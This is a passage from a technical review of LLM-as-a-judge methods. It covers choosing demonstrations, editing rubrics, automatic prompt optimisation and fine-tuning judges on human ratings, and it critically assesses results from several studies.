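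In *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of similar answers to an exam question that experts gave neighbouring grades. For example, two students might name the same force, but only one explains how it acts. Such a pair shows where the boundary between grades lies. The method tests many sets of 4 to 16 examples on a validation set and favours short sets that lead to accurate grading and contain many of these pairs. For each example, the model also explains why the answer deserves its grade and not the one above or below. All later answers are graded with the same final set.

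With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, exact agreement with the experts on questions for teachers was 0.59 with a fixed set of expert examples and 0.71 with the new method. On chemistry questions, it rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, rose from 0.54 to 0.67 on the questions for teachers and from 0.39 to 0.59 on the chemistry questions. These are among the best results for examples in direct assessment, and they measure agreement with human grades rather than the judge's consistency with itself.

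It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the boundary pairs. An older method that searches for accurate sets without looking for such pairs reached 0.66 and 0.76, so more than half of the improvement probably comes from the search itself. The rest could come from the pairs, the explanations or chance. Each of the four teacher tasks had only about 46 test answers, so the last 0.05 is about nine grades. Running the method with the pairs but without the new explanations would help separate their effects.

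The evidence is also mixed on whether the examples should cover the whole scale. In *CLIN*, examples with a mixture of high, medium and low scores worked better than examples with only high or only low scores. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), agreement with teachers was lower with a set covering all the grades than with a set of the best and worst essays or a mixed set. The sets differ in their essays as well as their grades, so these results may depend on the particular texts. Trying several sets with the same mix of scores would show how much the choice of texts matters.

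Most prompts show a single score for each example, which hides any disagreement among the raters. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt includes all five human ratings of each retrieved example, with the raters' reasons. This could show the judge which texts people find debatable, but it could also lead the judge to give middling scores whenever it is unsure. Testing for these effects would require comparing this prompt with one that uses single-score examples.

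Whatever the method, the evaluator needs two separate sets of human-rated texts besides the examples, one for choosing the best set of examples and one for measuring how well it works. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows why, using 97 short stories that people had rated for qualities such as empathy and authenticity. The researchers grouped a fifth of the stories by their ratings, picked examples to represent the groups and tested several models on the rest. On those same stories, the best single setup, Llama 3.1 70B with seven examples, had an average rank correlation of 0.61 with the human ratings. Using the best setup for each quality raised this to 0.64, compared with about 0.51 for an earlier judge without examples.

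That comparison is biased in favor of the examples, because the earlier judge was a different model, GPT-4o, and the researchers picked the best setups on the same stories they used to report the correlation. They then applied the judge to 60 pairs of new stories, each with one from a reasoning model and one from an ordinary model. The judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher average score in 98.3% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 55.2% of their votes. The seven readers agreed with one another very little, so no judge could have matched them closely, but their votes showed no preference nearly as strong as the judge's. The new stories came from stronger models and differed less in quality than the old ones, so a judge that had ranked the old stories fairly well could still be wrong about the new ones.

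## Changing the prompt and rubric in response to a diagnosis

When the prompt contains examples, the judge has to infer the raters' criteria from them. If the evaluator has already identified those criteria by reading the disagreements, it is simpler to state them in the prompt.

### What a prompt can fix

The sample coherence prompt describes a 1 and a 5 but leaves 2, 3 and 4 to the judge. It also doesn't mention factual errors, which some people would count against coherence and others wouldn't. One added sentence can fill a gap like this:

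| Cause | Sentence to add |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous criterion: the judge lowers the score for factual errors and the raters didn't | "Ignore factual errors when you score coherence." |
| Undefined scale point: the judge gives a 4 where the raters gave a 3 | "Give a 3 if every sentence is on topic but their order seems arbitrary." |
| Missing fact: the judge takes two names for one organisation as a change of subject | "'The Bureau' and 'the ABS' are the same organisation." |

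The missing rule should come from the raters or their original guidelines. Adding a rule that the raters never followed, even a sensible one, will make the judge's scores differ more from theirs.

A judge can also understand a criterion and still give the wrong reply. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a medical criterion that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that such an answer should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Asking the judge whether the answer requests more information, then reversing its reply, would avoid the double negative.

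Changing the prompt probably can't fix other causes of disagreement. Rewording the rubric won't make inconsistent human ratings consistent, and telling a judge how to score a wrong proof won't help it find the mistake. If standards a judge learned in training override the stated criteria, as seemed to happen with safety judges, neutral labels may help more than longer instructions. A prompt can make a lenient judge stricter, but rescaling its scores does this more predictably.

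A scoring error can come from the rubric or from how the judge applied it, and it isn't always obvious which. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026) separates the two using brief justifications that the judge gives for every score. This is a reasonable first step, but the judge's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, so any change to the prompt or rubric still needs to be tested.

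### One edit at a time, with a control

Almost any edit to a prompt changes some scores. If agreement rises after the evaluator defines a score of 3, the definition may have helped, or the judge may do better with a longer prompt. To help tell which, the evaluator can try a control edit of the same length and form that clarifies something the judge already gets right, such as what deserves a score of 1.

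The evaluator writes one edit for each cause and scores a set of unseen, human-rated texts with the original prompt, the control edit and the targeted edit, several times each. With $A$ as agreement with people, the gain from choosing the right part of the rubric is

$$A_{\text{targeted}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

The unseen texts must not include any that the evaluator read during the diagnosis, because the edit was written to fix those.

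Suppose that, out of 300 unseen texts, the targeted prompt matches the human score on 24 that the control prompt got wrong and misses it on 9 that the control got right. The net gain is 15 texts, or 5 percentage points. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The 9 new errors are also worth reading because they may show that the new rule is too broad.

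When a cause of disagreement is rare, an ordinary sample contains too few affected texts to test a fix well. If a rule applies to only 4% of texts, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, and even a perfect fix could raise agreement by at most 4 percentage points. It is better to collect extra texts that the rule covers and report their results separately, while keeping the ordinary sample to check for side effects.

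After testing the edits separately, the evaluator should test them together, because rules can conflict. The evaluator should also keep a final batch of rated texts unused until the prompt is finished, as when choosing examples.

### Clarifying what the judges disagree about

In the best test of targeted edits so far, Han and Kim used a control of this kind but chose their targets without human ratings. They reasoned that a rubric clause is probably unclear when several judges disagree about it. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into sub-criteria. Five judges then marked every sub-criterion as passed, failed or not applicable on a set of development texts. The procedure selected the sub-criteria on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, up to five and never more than half of those in a rubric. The editor rewrote each one after seeing the disputed texts and the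 judges' reasons. Where the development texts included clear passes and failures, the editor also added up to two pairs of them as examples.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored 400 summaries from SummEval, 1,000 items from HealthBench (medical conversations that physicians had checked against yes-or-no criteria) and 360 items from USR, a set of chatbot conversations. A fifth of each dataset served for development and the rest for evaluation. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before any evaluation call, and compared six versions of each rubric:

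- the original guidelines;
- a published judging prompt for the same kind of task;
- a single rewrite of the whole rubric by the editor, with no information about disagreements;
- the original rubric as a list of sub-criteria;
- the list with the contested clauses rewritten;
- the list with an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, rewritten by the same procedure.

The first number in each cell below is Krippendorff's alpha among the judges. The second is the agreement between their combined verdict and people, measured by Kendall correlation on SummEval, F1 on HealthBench and Spearman correlation on USR.

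| Rubric | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 / 0.501 | 0.375 / 0.681 | 0.659 / 0.730 |
| Published prompt | 0.541 / 0.506 | 0.369 / 0.619 | 0.670 / 0.728 |
| Single rewrite | 0.570 / 0.501 | 0.389 / 0.689 | 0.647 / 0.732 |
| List of sub-criteria | 0.556 / 0.480 | 0.358 / 0.681 | 0.663 / 0.730 |
| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 / 0.494 | 0.362 / 0.659 | 0.685 / 0.735 |
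| Random clauses rewritten | 0.572 / 0.516 | 0.359 / 0.665 | 0.678 / 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 over the original rubric (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 over the random-clause control. The procedure had therefore found clauses that the judges applied differently, and rewriting them made the judges more consistent with each other. But agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a gain of much more than 0.02 is unlikely.

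The other two datasets showed no clear effect on either kind of agreement. On HealthBench, the edited clauses applied to only 120 of the 799 evaluation items, so even a useful edit would have had little effect on the total. The random edits gave higher agreement with people than the targeted edits on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, but the intervals for all three differences include zero, barely so for SummEval.

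The judges could come to agree with one another without getting any closer to people. Suppose three judges read a clause one way and the other two read it as the human raters do. The editor has no access to the raters' reading. If it adopts the majority's reading, all five judges will agree, but the two that matched the raters will no longer do so. The procedure can also miss the worst clauses. If a clause leads all five judges to fail summaries that people pass, their agreement makes the clause look clear, so nobody edits it.

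The experiment therefore tests targeting by disagreement among judges, but not whether targeting by disagreement with people would work. As a compromise, Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation guidelines to decide how to resolve them. A fair test of targeting by disagreement with people would have to give the editor human scores for the random clauses as well as the targeted ones. Otherwise, any gain might come from the extra information rather than the choice of clause.

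### Examples, context and separate criteria

A rubric edit can also fail because it is the wrong kind of edit. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds using existing human scores and two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Human raters had scored student essays on four or five criteria each. The essays answered three questions, one persuasive and two about a text the students had read. Experts had also checked 250 chatbot answers to 50 instructions, using yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction.

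Each judge scored the criteria in three ways: all together in one prompt, in a separate prompt for each criterion, and in separate prompts that also included background on the task and examples of high, medium and low quality. These are the Kendall correlations with people, averaged over the criteria for each essay question:

| Task | GPT-4o: together | Separate | Separate, with context and examples | Llama: together | Separate | Separate, with context and examples |
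|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| First essay about a text | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Second essay about a text | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Huynh and colleagues conclude that representative examples and added context increase agreement. That holds for GPT-4o on essays, where agreement rose by an average of 0.02 to 0.09 over separate prompts, depending on the question. Llama's agreement barely rose, and it fell slightly on the persuasive essay. The researchers added examples and context in the same step, so we can't tell which helped GPT-4o.

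Asking the questions separately had a much larger effect on the instruction task. When the judges answered all the questions in one reply, they answered "yes" far too often, perhaps because each answer influenced the next. On essays, separate prompts improved Llama's results by about 0.03 on average and GPT-4o's by almost nothing.

The evidence that complex criteria hurt agreement is weaker. GPT-4o agreed with people better on most individual criteria than on the overall score for only one question, the persuasive essay, which had the most complex overall rubric. Llama didn't show this pattern on that question. The overall scores and the criterion scores also came from different human raters, so complexity isn't the only difference between them.

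Huynh and colleagues also found that cautious ways of combining criterion scores can lower agreement. They counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. If one essay gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3, and another gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, neither counts as better, although their averages are 4.6 and 2.4. On the persuasive essay, scores combined this way correlated with the human overall score at 0.40 at most for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Llama, while the judges' own overall scores reached 0.44 and 0.58. On the other two questions, the best combined result was within 0.015 of the judge's overall score. The researchers didn't try averaging the same criterion scores, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the rule. Some of the loss may come from the criteria, which included spelling and grammar. The raters who gave the overall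 scores had been told to ignore both.

### Splitting an evaluation into sub-questions

Many evaluators replace a single score with a checklist of narrower questions. *DnA-Eval* (2025), which splits an evaluation into parts and combines the results, reports improvements of up to 39.6%. That is the largest gain across several models and benchmarks, so a typical gain could be much smaller.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about direct assessment. They tested five ways of prompting a judge on expert-graded essays, biology answers and attempts to make chatbots misbehave. Giving the judge one complete rubric worked best, and its average errors were lower than those of simpler automatic graders by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale. Splitting the criteria did consistently worse than the simpler approaches. Presenting the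 rubric as a list of items seemed useful only for small models or very long lists of criteria.

Whether splitting an answer into claims helps may depend on what the judge is missing. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judges that check an answer claim by claim with judges that score it as a whole. Claim-by-claim checking did worse when the labels depended on how complete the answer was, because a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what it leaves out. Splitting the reference answer instead gave the judge a list of points to look for, and was the most accurate method on one of the datasets. When the labels depended on whether an answer repeated a misconception, checking its claims did about as well as a single overall judgment, and sometimes better.

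If the coded disagreements show that the judge tends to overlook omissions, the evaluator can split the reference answer into points. If the judge tends to overlook false statements, splitting the answer being scored into claims makes more sense. If neither error is common, splitting makes evaluation more expensive and adds a step that can go wrong.

A comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of sub-questions when the method uses human ratings to decide how much each one counts. The fitted weights will match those ratings partly by chance. With $p$ sub-questions and $n$ rated texts, answers that had nothing to do with quality would still be expected to explain this share of the variation in the human scores:

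$$\frac{p}{n-1}$$

For ten sub-questions and 50 texts, the share is 10/49, or about 20%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.45. On new texts, the correlation would be about zero. A fair comparison on new texts would also let the single-score judge use the same 50 ratings, for example to rescale its scores. If its agreement then rises as much as the checklist's, the gain came from the human ratings, not from splitting the score into sub-questions.

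### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

The evaluator can also have a program edit the prompt. In automatic prompt optimisation, a model usually scores some human-rated texts, the same or another model reads the errors and proposes a new prompt, and the program keeps the new prompt if it does better on other rated texts. This method uses human ratings to target the edits, which Han and Kim's procedure deliberately avoided, but the program may change many things at once and need not identify what caused the errors.

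Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, used 100 rated essays to suggest changes and 100 others to choose between rubrics. In each of ten rounds, a model scored ten essays, saw the human scores and rewrote the rubric. The final test used separate essays, 179 from a US school writing task (ASAP) and 1,100 by learners of English (TOEFL11). Quadratic weighted kappa before and after was:

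| Starting rubric | ASAP | TOEFL11 |
|---|---|---|
| Official, detailed | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Simplified version | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| Scale only, with no criteria | 0.17 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

The revised rubrics improved agreement for four of the five models on ASAP but only two on TOEFL11. Starting with an almost empty rubric gave the best final result on both datasets, which suggests that the official wording contributed little once the program had human scores to learn from.

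Much of the ASAP gain may come from changes in how the judge uses the score scale, which affect kappa but not correlation. In Huynh and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's overall scores for the same essay question had a Kendall correlation of 0.44 with human scores, so a kappa as low as 0.26 doesn't necessarily mean poor ranking. This is only a hint, because the prompts and scoring methods differed. A lookup table fitted to the same 200 essays would show how much the new rubric adds beyond rescaling, but Harada and colleagues did not report one.

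### How an optimised prompt fits a small sample

The revised rubrics contained many rules of the form "if an essay has this feature, give it this score". Ten essays are very few to learn such rules from. If 30% of essays deserve a 5, and an irrelevant feature, such as a personal anecdote, appears in two of the ten, there is a 9% chance that both essays have a 5, which would make the anecdote look like a mark of quality. With 20 such independent features, the chance that at least one looks perfectly predictive is $1 - 0.91^{20}$, or 85%. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that rubrics that a program keeps splitting can similarly end up tracking stylistic quirks of the sampled answers.

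Checking each new rubric on other essays removes many of these false rules, but choosing the best of many rubrics brings back some of the problem. Suppose each of 13 prompts is right 60% of the time, and the program tests each on 50 texts. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 13 would score about 72% on average, 12 points above its true accuracy. Similar prompts make many of the same errors, and if their results correlate at 0.75, this false gain halves to about 6 points. With the same correlation and 500 texts, it would be about 2 points.

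Some published tests are even smaller. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), an optimiser built a prompt from 20 rated answers, and agreement on ten others rose from 0.80 to 0.86. On completeness, disagreements fell from seven to five. The paper's average errors for completeness, −0.12 and −0.08, fit seven and five half-point errors among 30 scores, although the test had only ten answers. Either each test answer counted three times, or the 30 scores included the 20 answers used to build the prompt.

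A prompt can also fit the mix of scores in the sample used to revise it. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had a small GPT-5.4 model score a stream of 500 turns from online shopping conversations for problems such as bias and toxicity. Optimisers revised the prompt six times, using the human scores of earlier turns. In one experiment, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. One optimiser generated 12 new rubrics at a time and kept the best, or the current one if none was better. Its prompt's average error was 58% lower than the original prompt's just before the change, but 12% higher just after. By the last 83 turns, after further revisions, its error was again lower than the original's, by 25%.

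The optimised prompt's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points, while these percentages imply that the original prompt's error fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6. The original prompt apparently suited the new scores better than the old ones, so the optimiser may have learned mainly to correct that prompt's use of the scale for the earlier mix of scores. A rule that gave every turn the most common score would show a similar collapse. Kleinkop and colleagues say that the result is consistent with overspecialisation but doesn't prove it, and each figure is the median of only three streams. However, an optimiser that only chose examples for the prompt kept its advantage of about 40% through the change when Gemma 4 was the judge.

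An optimiser that does no harm may still improve agreement only slightly. *AltRA-Test* (2026) includes results for GEPA, an optimiser that has a model reflect on a prompt's errors and then revises the prompt. On two datasets, GEPA changed the agreement scores of six small open models by between −0.02 and +0.06. On the hate-speech data, adding a few examples raised scores by 0.08 to 0.16. Automatic optimisation also did poorly in Dev and colleagues' comparison, often because the prompts overfitted the validation data. Those data were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how the same optimiser would perform with real human ratings.

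The gains also depend on the judge. In Kleinkop and colleagues' tests, the optimisers that gave the best value were mostly different for GPT and Gemma. Similarly, added context and examples helped GPT-4o but not Llama. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to tune a prompt on 540 items that the researchers had labelled without seeing the judge's scores. When they tried the finished prompt with other models, Claude Opus 5 agreed best with their labels on both the tuning items and 108 held-out ones. They chose Kimi K3 because Opus was too expensive to run on the full dataset. An evaluator who changes the judge should repeat the held-out test, even if the prompt stays the same.

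## Building fine-tuning data from a diagnosis

If a better prompt doesn't bring a judge's scores close enough to human scores, the evaluator can fine-tune the judge on human scores. Training only on the disagreements found during the diagnosis is risky, even though they show where the judge goes wrong. They contain more faulty human labels than a random sample does, and a judge trained only on its mistakes may start to misjudge texts it used to score correctly.

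### How judges are fine-tuned

Supervised fine-tuning uses texts that humans have already scored. The judge gets its usual prompt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the human score more probable. Many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small set of added weights, because it needs much less memory.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one and limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Each disagreement between the judge and a human rater provides such a pair, with the human score as the better reply and the judge's score as the worse one.

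In reinforcement learning with reasoning, the judge reasons in writing before it scores, and training rewards replies that end in the right score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical sequence, in which the judge first learns to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning and scores and is then trained with GRPO. In GRPO, the judge writes several replies to each text, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

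GRPO gets no training signal from a text if all the replies to it earn the same reward, so the useful texts are those the judge scores correctly only some of the time. If a judge gives the human score 95% of the time on each text and writes eight replies per text, all eight will be right on about 66% of the texts, and those texts add nothing to training. Texts on which the judge never gives the human score also add nothing, and these may include its worst errors.

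### Learning from another model's verdicts

Early fine-tuned judges mostly learned from GPT-4. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on GPT-4's scores for pairs of answers to 100,000 questions. It reports over 90% agreement with GPT-4 and compares this with a maximum of 82% between people on MT-Bench. But the 90% shows that the models copied GPT-4 well, including any mistakes.

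These judges were also sensitive to prompt format. Those trained without reference answers did poorly when the prompt included one, and vice versa. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Huang and colleagues concluded more broadly in 2024 that fine-tuned judges can do well in particular settings but can't replace GPT-4 in general. In *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025), Hu, Xia and colleagues also ran into the prompt format problem when they gave their own prompt to two earlier fine-tuned judges. One returned no valid scores, and the other completed only about 70% of the task.

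Hu and colleagues' own judge, Themis, is a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, trained on about 14,000 evaluations by GPT-4. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they tested it mainly against human scores. On 3,393 answers scored from 1 to 5, its average error was 0.76 points, compared with 1.32 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size and 0.69 for GPT-4. They also trained it on reworded criteria and different scales so that customers could write their own prompts. In a separate comparison, this cut the error slightly further.

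Themis shows that a small judge can learn to agree more closely with human raters by copying a large judge. The small judge still agreed with the raters slightly less than the large one did, so this kind of training is little help when the large judge is the one that disagrees with them.

### Three models trained on human ratings

Mukherjee and colleagues found that untrained judges share standards with one another but not with people, and they also tested whether training on human labels could correct this. They trained three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Aya Expanse and Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages). The judges scored answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam from 0 to 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

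The training data consisted of 5,683 human scores, about 470 per criterion and language, and 2,935 comparisons in which a person had preferred one answer to another. The test used 405 answers, and none of its questions appeared in the training data. The table gives the spread of the judges' scores as a fraction of the human spread, averaged over the models tested, and each model's correlation with people over all four criteria:

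| Stage | Spread | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.32 | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.011 |
| No training, examples in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.019 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.07 | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.098 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 1.08 | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.107 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with examples in every prompt | 0.65 | 0.177 | – | – |
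| DPO, with examples in the scoring prompt | 0.63 | 0.184 | – | – |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated score compression but improved the ranking much less. The average correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.13, mostly because of Aya, which started near zero. On the researchers' angle measure, where 90° means no relation to human scores, the judges stayed at 87 to 88° throughout.

The wider spread may even have made individual scores less accurate. At a correlation of 0.13, squared error is smallest when the judge's spread is 13% of the human raters' spread. Ignoring leniency, the earlier error formula applied to the average figures gives a squared error of 1.05 times the human variance before training and 1.88 times after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Training may have reduced leniency enough to make up for this increase, but spread and correlation can't show whether it did.

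Mukherjee and colleagues also split each change in the scores into three parts: a stretching of the judge's original ranking, a turn towards the human ranking, and everything else. The turn towards the human ranking never made up more than 3.5% of the change. This share looks small partly because it is a squared correlation, so 3.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.19. Even the correlation of 0.36 between two people on the subjective criteria of the researchers' other benchmark would count as only 13%. Still, everything else made up between 67% and 99% of the change.

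Training also lowered the correlation for completeness from 0.134 to 0.079. Some of this drop may be chance, because with 405 answers a correlation on one criterion has a standard error of about 0.05. Accuracy scores were more than twice as spread out as people's after training.

The best correlation, 0.184, came from a version of Sarvam-M trained with DPO and given three human-rated examples per prompt when it scored. But Sarvam-M without DPO also reached 0.184 with examples. The two differed visibly only in completeness, which improved only with both training and examples. Another version, trained with one example in each prompt, had a correlation of 0.106 when it scored with one example and 0.177 when the same weights were used with three. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the examples.

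Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether rescaling could do as well by fitting a linear rescaling to the scores of two fine-tuned judges, but neither judge reached 0.184. This was almost inevitable because a linear rescaling can only change how the four criteria combine. The test still supports the view that the examples improved the ranking itself.

A correlation of 0.184 is very low, with the judge's scores accounting for about 3% of the variation in people's scores. Untrained GPT-5.5 reached 0.123, while two people's scores correlate at 0.36 to 0.47 on the other benchmark. The health data has no human baseline because its ratings are merged. If the raters often disagreed, noisy labels would have limited both the training and the test. The trained models' correlations are probably also a little too high, because the researchers used the test answers to pick the best version of each model.

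### Evidence that training helps more

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, but they measured consistency. Their benchmark, SAGE, shows a judge two answers in both orders and counts how often the verdicts conflict. On difficult pairs, five of six fine-tuned judges had 21 to 35% fewer conflicts than the models they were built from, and the sixth had 10% more.

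SAGE uses no human labels, and a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score. Feng and colleagues did find that, among 13 general-purpose models, those with more conflicts also made more errors on two labelled benchmarks, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. But a judge fine-tuned on pairs might become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that human ratings can improve a judge's scores. The study used replies from shopping chatbots that three people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, with 9,615 replies for training and 1,941 for testing. Its method, soft prompt tuning, is similar to fine-tuning but leaves the model's weights unchanged. It learns 32 vectors that work like extra words at the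 start of the prompt.

Agreement with people rose for all four small models on all three criteria. The best of the four, Qwen 3.5 9B, agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on every criterion. The gain in judging toxicity partly carried over to ToxiGen, which has 940 texts from outside shopping. All four models improved on it, and the best reached an alpha of 0.62.

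Some of these gains are large because the models did so poorly before fine-tuning. With a short rubric, the Qwen models gave mostly 1s and 2s for bias and toxicity, and Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the toxicity scale. Llama's alpha for toxicity was −0.54 with the short rubric, 0.64 with the raters' full guidelines and about 0.75 after fine-tuning, so the guidelines alone produced about nine tenths of the gain. Learning which end of the scale is bad would also have helped on ToxiGen.

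Training still beat the guidelines for every model and criterion. The result can't come only from learning which scores are common, because a judge that gave every reply the same score would have an alpha of zero or less. It is unclear how much of the gain is better ranking and how much is better use of the scale, because Janusko and colleagues don't report correlations or a comparison with simple rescaling. They also don't report a held-out-human baseline, and they used the test set to choose between two versions of each trained judge.

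The amount of data may explain part of the contrast with Mukherjee's study. Janusko and colleagues had 9,615 replies per criterion, each labelled with the average of three ratings, while Mukherjee and colleagues had about 1,400 scores per criterion across three languages. The tasks, models and training methods also differ, so this is only a guess.

When Janusko and colleagues removed the written rubric and trained the vectors without it, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people just as well. If the vectors can hold the whole scoring rule, later changes to the written rubric may have little effect until someone retrains the judge.

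Cao and colleagues give the best indication of how much data fine-tuning needs, although they tested pairwise comparison and some of their labels came from AI. Fine-tuning on 256 labelled pairs from each of 17 sources changed the accuracy of four judges by −2.1 to +1.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the full training set of roughly 37,500 pairs added 1.6 to 9.2 points. Their other method, which refits only the weights, added 1.7 to 4.1 points with 256 labels per source. Reweighting or a lookup table is therefore the better first choice with a few hundred labels.

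### Choosing the training cases

The cause of a disagreement determines which training cases could correct it:

| Cause | Cases to add |
|---|---|
| Missed error | The same text with and without the error |
| Strictness about wording | Several acceptable wordings of one answer |
| Credit for surface features | Long and short versions with the same content |
| Missing knowledge | Texts with the missing fact or a reference answer in the prompt |
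| Ambiguous rubric | None until the rubric states the rule, then texts scored under the new version |

As in the tests of single features, people should score every version. Zhu and colleagues used similar pairs in *JudgeLM* to reduce position bias. They swapped the two answers in a training case, along with GPT-4's scores for them, so the order no longer predicted the winner.

Training a judge on more cases of the kind it gets wrong doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues trained ten judges, each on 800 evaluations from a single kind of task. The judges trained on translation and programming became worse at judging those tasks, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of GPT-4's evaluations.

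The labels should come from the panel the judge is meant to match. Combining SummEval's experts and crowdworkers, for example, would train a judge towards an average that matches neither group's ratings. The raters should again work without seeing the judge's scores.

Even good labels become less reliable when the evaluator selects disagreements. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, 5% of the human labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. The judge and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements with a faulty label is

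$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = 0.17$$

A training set made only of disagreements would contain more than three times as many wrong labels as a random one. If the judge were better, and wrong on only 10% of questions, the share of wrong labels among the disagreements would rise to 32%.

New blind ratings can correct this, but they should replace the old ones. Averaging the two would keep part of the problem, because the selection favours texts whose original ratings happened to be wrong in the opposite direction from the judge's scores.

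Disputed texts need different treatment, since there may be no single correct score. If three people give a text 3, 3 and 5, the rounded mean is 4, a score that nobody chose. Janusko and colleagues trained on rounded means of this kind. The alternative is to include the text once with each rater's score. If $q_k$ is the share of raters who gave score $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the judge assigns to it, supervised training then minimises

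$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

which is smallest when $p_k = q_k$. The judge would learn to put two thirds of its probability on 3 and one third on 5. Its probability-weighted score would be 3.67, the raters' actual mean.

Any money for more ratings should go to texts where the answer is uncertain because there are few labels, not to texts on which many people have already disagreed. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty statistically. The method was tested on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Using it to choose a tenth of the pairs for further labels removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by overall uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so this simpler rule is probably good enough. The judge's stated confidence did not predict its errors.

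The training set also needs texts that the judge already scores correctly. Suppose a judge scores a fifth of texts one point too high and the rest correctly. If it trains only on that fifth, it can fit the data perfectly by subtracting a point from every score, which would make the other four fifths wrong. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a way to choose texts for labelling that favours those with a high predicted chance of error but draws 10% of the sample uniformly at random. The best share of correctly scored texts for training a judge is unknown, and it may need to be much larger than 10%.

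Oversampling can also change the mix of scores. An early version of Themis gave far too many 4s, and Hu and colleagues found that about 56% of its training evaluations had that score. Removing some of them cut the average error from 1.07 to 0.91 points. Weighting the examples can also correct the balance. If disagreements make up 25% of all texts but 50% of the training set, weighting them by 0.5 and the other texts by 1.5 restores the original proportions while still training the judge on more distinct examples of its errors.

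The evaluator should set the test texts aside before the diagnosis begins and split the data by source, not by individual text. If a judge is trained on some of SummEval's summaries of an article and tested on others, it can do well by learning which articles' summaries got high scores.

### Targeted data against random data

The idea that a diagnosis produces better training data is a reasonable guess. Nobody appears to have tested it by training one judge on diagnosed disagreements with human raters and another on the same amount of random data, then comparing the two.

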